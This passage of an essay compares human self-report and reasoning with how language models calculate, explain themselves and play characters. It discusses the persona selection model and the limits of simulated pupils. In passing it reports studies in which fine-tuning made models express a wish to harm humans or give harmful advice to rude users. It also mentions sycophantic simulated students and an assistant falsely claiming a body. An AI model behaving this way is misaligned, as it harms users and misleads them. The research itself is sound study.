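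Nisbett and Wilson use results like these to derive a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Claude's statement that it carried the 1 would fail this test even if it were true, because anyone who knows school arithmetic could have written it without examining the model.

The theory also predicts that people's reports will be accurate where a culture has explicit rules for what to do, especially where people get feedback on whether they follow them. Nisbett and Wilson's example is car mechanics, who can say fairly accurately what they consider when diagnosing an engine. School arithmetic also has explicit rules, and a teacher who marks a pupil's working checks the method as well as the answer. Claude learned the same rules from text, without such checks. So when Claude explains its addition using a plausible theory of how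 people add, the explanation tends to be false, even though it would tend to be true of a pupil.

### Were the shoppers wrong?

Critics have disputed what these experiments show, including the best known, in which Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

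Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reply that position was probably not the direct cause. A shopper might examine the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, this rule always leads to the last one, and the shopper is right to say that they judged by quality and not by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

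The objection seems right to me about position, though the shoppers were still wrong to think that one pair was better. The rule is only a possible explanation. People examined the stockings from left to right, but nobody asked them whether they had used the rule.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. Sher and Winkielman (2014) respond that Newell and Shanks's review understates the evidence for unconscious influences.

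A much larger test supports a more favourable view. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In two of them, people made 100 choices between homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 in a study of choices between films. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy, but their accounts were less accurate than the person's own, so the participants passed the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

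People were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the information. Morris and colleagues also asked whether people had used simplifying rules, such as considering only one feature. The standardised coefficient linking reports to behaviour was between 0.22 and 0.27 for these rules, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. Some of the gap may exist because it is hard to identify a rule from someone's choices. But someone's explanation of how they added numbers also describes how they combined information, so the lower figures are more relevant here.

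### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

The closest human parallel to Claude's explanation comes from children's arithmetic. Siegler and Stern (1998) gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the answer has to be 18. Siegler (2006) explains in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* that researchers can detect this shortcut without relying on what the child says, because the shortcut takes far less time than calculating.

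The researchers tested 39 children in the first of eight weekly sessions and followed the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in that session. After each problem, they asked the child how they had solved it. If a child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but said they had added and subtracted, the researchers counted this as unconscious use of the shortcut.

Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported it. The average solution time fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three problems before a child first used the shortcut to under 3 seconds on the problem where the child first used it. Eighty per cent of the children reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it. Most of the children who had received only A + B − B problems went back to calculating at first when they returned a week later, and had to find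 the shortcut again.

These children gave a correct answer by one method and described another, more familiar one, as Claude does. But a child might have noticed the shortcut and thought the researcher wanted to hear about proper calculation. Social pressure of this kind can affect reports. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) gave college students different instructions before simple arithmetic, some favouring memory and others calculation, and the strategies the students reported shifted to match. From the reports alone, we can't tell whether the instructions changed how the students calculated or only how they described it.

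Siegler describes a computer simulation that offers another explanation for the children's delay. In it, a child can report a strategy once the number of times the child has used it, multiplied by its average duration, reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 12, a child could report a 12-second calculation after using it once, but would need to use a 3-second shortcut four times. The simulation reproduces the order in which children's strategies appeared, but Siegler and a colleague designed it to, so the threshold remains a hypothesis.

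Children's reports still have some value. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, 106 Dutch pupils explained how they had solved simple multiplications, and their explanations mostly fitted known patterns in speed, accuracy and errors. Such reports seem least reliable when a method is new and very fast. A language model's forward pass is also fast, but the more important similarity may be that neither the child's method nor the forward pass leaves steps that anyone could later describe.

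### "I carried the one"

Suppose an adult answers 95 at once and then says, "I carried the one." They may actually have added 60 and taken away 1, which would make the report false. But the adult can usually carry out the school method on paper, and has probably done so hundreds of times. When Siegler and Stern's children misdescribed the shortcut, they said they had added and subtracted all three numbers, which they had really done on other problems only minutes before.

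Claude can use the school method, including carrying, when it writes out the steps, just as the adult can. When it gives an immediate answer and then claims to have carried the 1, it too is describing a method it can use but didn't use that time. If Claude could only give immediate answers, it would be describing a method it had never used. So we can't generally distinguish people from models by whether they misreport which method they used or describe one they have never used.

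A narrower difference remains, because people can carry without writing anything down. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head by the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, keeps the 1 in mind and adds it to the next column. Morris and colleagues give the steps of mental arithmetic as a standard example of mental events that people can report. Adults are also generally slower and less accurate when a sum involves a carry, which is evidence of carrying beyond what people say. So "I carried the one" can be a true description of a person's silent calculation, while for Claude adding 36 and 59 it could be true only of written steps.

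This difference doesn't hold for every model or every sum. For example, Gemma 2 9B looks ahead for carries, so the explanation "I carried the 1" would be partly correct for it.

The children and Claude also differ in whether practice helps them correct mistaken reports. The children soon began to report the shortcut as they continued to use it. Claude has no comparable way to discover how it adds by doing more sums in a conversation, although further training might provide one.

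### Comparing people and models at the same level of detail

Part of the apparent contrast arises because researchers can examine a model much more closely than a person. They know that Claude has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When a person says 6 + 9 is 15, psychologists may know only that the person reports remembering the answer. Brain scans can show which regions are active, but no one can trace the signals between nerve cells that produce the 15.

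Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They point out that this only raises the question of how he remembered his uncle's surname. Similarly, an account of addition such as "Six and nine is fifteen, carry the one" can accurately list intermediate results without explaining how the person produced any of them.

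We therefore have no good reason to call Claude's handling of 6 + 9 inhuman, since the corresponding human process might look just as odd if we could trace it. We have better reason to call Claude's method of combining a last digit with an estimate inhuman. People usually solve two-digit sums in steps slow enough to notice, and none of the strategies they report resembles this one. Their reports would miss a fast, unconscious process, but mental arithmetic also uses working memory, which is further evidence that the steps are real.

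People can report the intermediate steps of a calculation more accurately than Claude can. A person who has worked through a sum mentally can often say what the intermediate results were, and will usually be right. When Claude explains an answer it gave immediately, it gets the 6 + 9 roughly right but describes a carry it didn't perform. This advantage doesn't extend to whatever produces each step, which neither a person nor Claude has been shown to describe accurately, or to the hidden influences that led Maier's participants to credit the wrong hint.

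## Errors and abilities of the characters that models play

If a model reaches its answers differently from a person, it should also make different mistakes. Some arithmetic errors fit this, such as answering 400 to 256 + 142 after looking only one column ahead. But most requests don't involve arithmetic, and a character, usually the helpful assistant, answers them. A mistake can therefore come from the character, who might not know the answer, or from the predictor, which might be unable to play the character properly.

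### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that AI assistants behave like humans because developers build them out of human characters. According to this theory, which they present as an old idea and support with evidence, the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.

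*The persona selection model* formally describes a pretrained network as having a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example is evidence about which one is real. For example, a network might give a careful Assistant a probability of 0.9 and a malicious one 0.1. If the careful one would slip a security hole into a user's code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, a single training example with such a hole raises the probability of the malicious Assistant to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. The theory treats training as having roughly this effect, although no network does the calculation explicitly.

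This would explain some experimental results. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm humans. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The theory predicts this difference, because a careful assistant would also write insecure code on request. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

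Assistants also describe themselves as people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. According to *persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the theory, the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

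The evidence from inside the network is more direct. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for inner conflict is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about people who face one. A "panic" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to threats to shut the Assistant down and to descriptions of panicking people. Some features of this kind also affect behaviour, since strengthening one for sarcasm or secrecy makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

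Much of this structure exists before post-training. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and in the pretrained versions the same direction picks out helpful, professional humans. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the post-trained model. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers could read emotional content from the activity of pretrained models as accurately as from post-trained ones. But *The Assistant Axis* describes post-trained models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant's region of internal activity.

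*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether human characters in stories can change the Assistant. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on only harmless stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9 per cent. The Assistant also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, for example from helpful people more than from dismissive ones. The researchers think the results may conflict with the persona selection model, because stories without any AIs give the network no obvious reason to change how it represents the Assistant. But the results support the broader idea that the network represents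 the Assistant as similar to certain humans.

This evidence concerns temperament, emotion and habits. It doesn't show that the network calculates or remembers as a person does, and Marks and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common the leftover features are.

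### Who makes the odd mistakes?

Assistants have made mistakes that hardly any adult would make. They have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and given bizarre answers to slightly altered riddles. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning but began its reply by saying that this was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true.

Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have chosen the number for some other purpose, such as a hidden message to readers. Only the third possibility would count against their theory, and they think most odd mistakes happen because the author, in this case the network, doesn't know better. The network is producing a knowledgeable helper as well as it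 can, but it has trouble counting letters because its input consists of tokens, which usually contain several letters each. They think the contradiction about 3 + 5 may instead arise because the network has learned both that the Assistant tends to answer "no" to simple questions of this kind and that the Assistant knows arithmetic.

On the opposing reading, the mistakes come from the predictor and are evidence that it doesn't work like a person. The Substack essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that people make mistakes too, so the kind of mistake matters. Its example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A. This suggests that the model stores facts differently than people do.

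The two readings overlap more than they seem to. If an author gets the boiling point wrong out of ignorance, the mistake is evidence about the author. Marks and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the intentions are human-like and that the network's abilities limit how well it carries them out. But any mistake could be explained as a human-like intention poorly executed, so the theory needs a test that could show it to be false.

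An experimenter could investigate the source of a mistake by putting the same question to different characters. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* compares a network to a stage and its characters to animatronic dolls. The essay predicts that the characters will share non-human failings in a way that real people don't, because all the dolls on a stage are made from the same stock of parts. If a maths teacher, a bored teenager and the Assistant all say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the mistake comes from the predictor, but if only the Assistant says it, the mistake is part of how the network portrays the Assistant. By this test, miscounting letters should persist across characters, and the confusion about 3 + 5 should disappear when the character changes, if Marks and colleagues have explained it correctly.

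The test needs a control, because the Assistant's traits can affect what the model writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would help poison a city's water supply. Although the model was writing as the user, it gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. In many variants of this experiment, the pretrained network gave the two outcomes nearly even odds. A mistake shared by all of a post-trained model's characters could therefore come from the Assistant, unless the pretrained network also makes it.

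### Mistakes predicted from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in advance that a network trained to predict text would make fewer mistakes when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 12 turns "Well" into "Iqxx". The decoding method is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the corresponding figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

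GPT-4 also did better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. In shift ciphers, a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. The model correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2.

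People also find likely sentences easier to decode, because they can guess the rest of a word from its first letters. But a person who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12, only more slowly. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse has the right number of words, and its first four words have the right lengths, so GPT-4 had used some information from the cipher. A person who got lost at that point would probably leave a gap or write nonsense rather than finish with a fluent sentence unrelated to the rest of the message. Nothing about a competent assistant calls for this mistake either, so it is better evidence about the predictor than about the character.

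These figures are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 100 per cent when it made acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letters. But its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, and on the cipher it ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

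Near-perfect scores can also hide a difference in difficulty. o1 made both kinds of acronym almost perfectly, but it wrote far more reasoning tokens for the rare kind. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, and they may no longer fail at these tasks. The amount of reasoning they need could still show which problems are hard for them, just as psychologists use the time people take on a problem to judge how hard it is.

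Tests designed for people would probably miss such differences. McCoy and colleagues warn that human exams show where models overlap with us, but not where they have weaknesses that we don't share. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also criticise the habit of measuring models mainly against human benchmarks.

### A model trained on human choices

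In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model, Centaur, behave like a person. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in words and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict what people would do next.

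They then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for existing cognitive models, which psychologists had built for particular tasks, and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than those models in all but one of the experiments. It also predicted choices in a version of an experiment that used a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and in logical reasoning tasks, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

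Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times. They pick the first machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and pick the second for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right. But if the program plays by itself, it keeps picking the first machine even after it stops paying.

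Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a similar example to explain why they let Centaur play by itself. In a task where a different machine became the better one halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting individual choices, but it adapted more like a standard model of learning, which the comparison used as the typical pattern instead of human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data, players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the current one.

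Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself and reached a more favourable conclusion. One of their tests was the horizon task, in which people explore an uncertain option more when they have more choices left. Centaur won about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur the way it affects people. The studies measured different things, and players can win the same amount with different patterns of choices. The pattern of choices is the better evidence here, because psychologists designed the task to detect it.

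Other critics, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, tested whether Centaur stays within human limits. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story reprinted by Kritik Bakis. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that Centaur can recall so many digits because nothing in the prompt fades or interferes with anything else.

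Binz and colleagues found that Centaur accounted for human response times better than the cognitive models did. They didn't ask Centaur for a time, but estimated how long people had hesitated from how evenly it spread its probability over the possible choices. This finding is compatible with the result for speed. Centaur's probabilities can contain information about when people slow down, even though Centaur takes one forward pass to choose a single token whether the choice is easy or hard.

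Some of the criticism is less convincing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the cognitive models did, and Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't understand instructions. But the prompts still contained the participants' earlier choices, which didn't follow the new instruction, so a good predictor should have ignored that instruction. A better sign of a shortcut is that Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when it saw only the sequence of earlier choices. It did best with the original text, so it was also relying partly on the rest of the prompt.

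A good fit to human choices also doesn't show that a model uses a human process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method could fit almost any behaviour, including that of non-humans. A theory of memory, by contrast, rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. A critique also titled *Centaur* argues that the model lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Centaur seems to show human limits only where its training data included people reaching those limits.

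### Playing a pupil

Schools and software companies have reason to want characters that are worse at a subject than the network that plays them, because simulated pupils could help to train teachers or test lessons. It is easy to make a simulated pupil that gets 40 per cent of its answers wrong, but its mistakes are useful only if real pupils would make them for the same reasons.

*Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Bauer, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that distinguish one kind of mistake from another. In one, a short Python program checks whether a list contains anything and whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check and prints "safe". A novice who thinks Python always makes both checks would expect an error message, because an empty list has no first item. Only that one of the three wrong options fits the misconception,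 so a simulated novice who picked wrong answers at random would choose it a third of the time.

When a model has to write the code itself, how closely its errors resemble students' errors depends on the difficulty of the task. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on problems that students struggled with more, the simulated errors were more varied but less like the students' own code.

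*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) is about how a model can make the same mistake as the character it plays but through different reasoning. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would write 52 − 17 = 45. So would a child who correctly borrows a ten to get 12 − 7 = 5 but forgets to reduce the 5 in the tens column. A teacher could tell them apart by setting 52 − 18, which the first child would answer with 46 and the second with 44. A model that is only imitating "a child who wrote 45" has no particular reason to give either answer.

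*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests whether a simulated student has a definite misconception. Real students should be more likely to correct themselves when a teacher addresses their misconception than when the teacher talks about something else. The researchers told seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then gave them various kinds of feedback. The models often changed their answers, but at nearly the same rate whatever the feedback, so their scores for responding selectively were close to zero.

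The prompts didn't name the misconception behind the wrong answer, so a model may sometimes have assumed a different one. That could explain why relevant feedback had no special effect, but not why irrelevant feedback worked so well. The researchers attribute the results to sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give way to the user.

If so, the Assistant character is affecting how the model plays the pupil. Marks and colleagues discuss cases like this, in which one simulated character plays another and may distort the part. All seven models had gone through post-training, which rewards an assistant for accepting corrections and reaching right answers. Researchers could test this explanation by having a pretrained network continue the transcript of a real lesson. If its pupils gave up their mistakes less readily, post-training would be the likely cause.

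Researchers who want models to predict pupils' mathematical errors reliably have typically fine-tuned them to do so, according to *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026). *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* mentions another approach, which is to write each known misconception as a small program that generates the pupil's steps. The program guarantees that the error follows from the misconception, so the result is not evidence that the language model could have produced the error unaided. Yudkowsky's actress could reproduce your mistakes because she knew you well, but today's simulated pupils given only a prompt mostly sound like pupils and get answers wrong without reproducing a pupil's particular mistakes.

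### Does anything hold a character at human level?

Even if a network has trouble playing a character less able than itself, it might still be unable to play one more able than any human. It is also hard to say whether an assistant falls within the range of human ability, because its abilities are so uneven. According to Marks and colleagues, models with generally advanced mathematical abilities have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The answer depends on the task and on whether we compare the assistant with an expert in each field or with one person who attempts everything.

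Training a model only to predict human text can give a character broader abilities than any person could acquire in a lifetime. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* notes that a character can draw on the network's knowledge of its entire training text, and so can speak dozens of languages and know local facts from all over the world.

Prediction does limit a character's abilities in other ways. Suppose people have posted complete proofs of some conjecture online, and all of them are wrong. A network that does nothing but predict text well should then follow the heading "Proof of the conjecture" with another flawed attempt, even if it could find a correct proof. A prompt might avoid this by stating that a computer had checked the proof, much as naming the winner at the start of a chess record makes strong moves more likely to follow. Even then, the network would write a correct proof only if it could find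 one.

Reinforcement learning removes this obstacle, because it can reward any proof that passes a check. It is less clear how much new ability it creates. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out what a network can already do. They also cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models, fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles, seemed to acquire the ability to solve them from scratch. Networks that learned chess and Go purely through reinforcement learning, without human games, became better than every human player.

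The results for o1 are consistent with both effects. Training on reasoning nearly closed the performance gap between rare and common tasks, but how likely the answer was still affected performance. To separate the two effects in today's models, researchers could have a pretrained network and its post-trained version attempt the same hard problems thousands of times with the same tools. If the pretrained network also succeeded occasionally, reinforcement learning would have made an existing ability reliable, but if it never did, the ability would more likely be new.

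Reinforcement learning may also help explain why the assistant's abilities are so uneven. A program can check proofs written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, so a developer can reward correct ones millions of times. No program can tell as reliably whether a client would accept a piece of design work. This can't be the whole explanation, because a program can also check whether an assistant has counted letters correctly.

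The persona selection model does not restrict the Assistant to human-level abilities. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new abilities, and say that the network then learns that the Assistant has them. On this theory, an assistant could have the temperament of a helpful professional and abilities that no professional has. They also write that a network's abilities limit how well it can play a human-like character. They are referring to mistakes like the one about "strawberry", but the network's limits can also be far above a human's.
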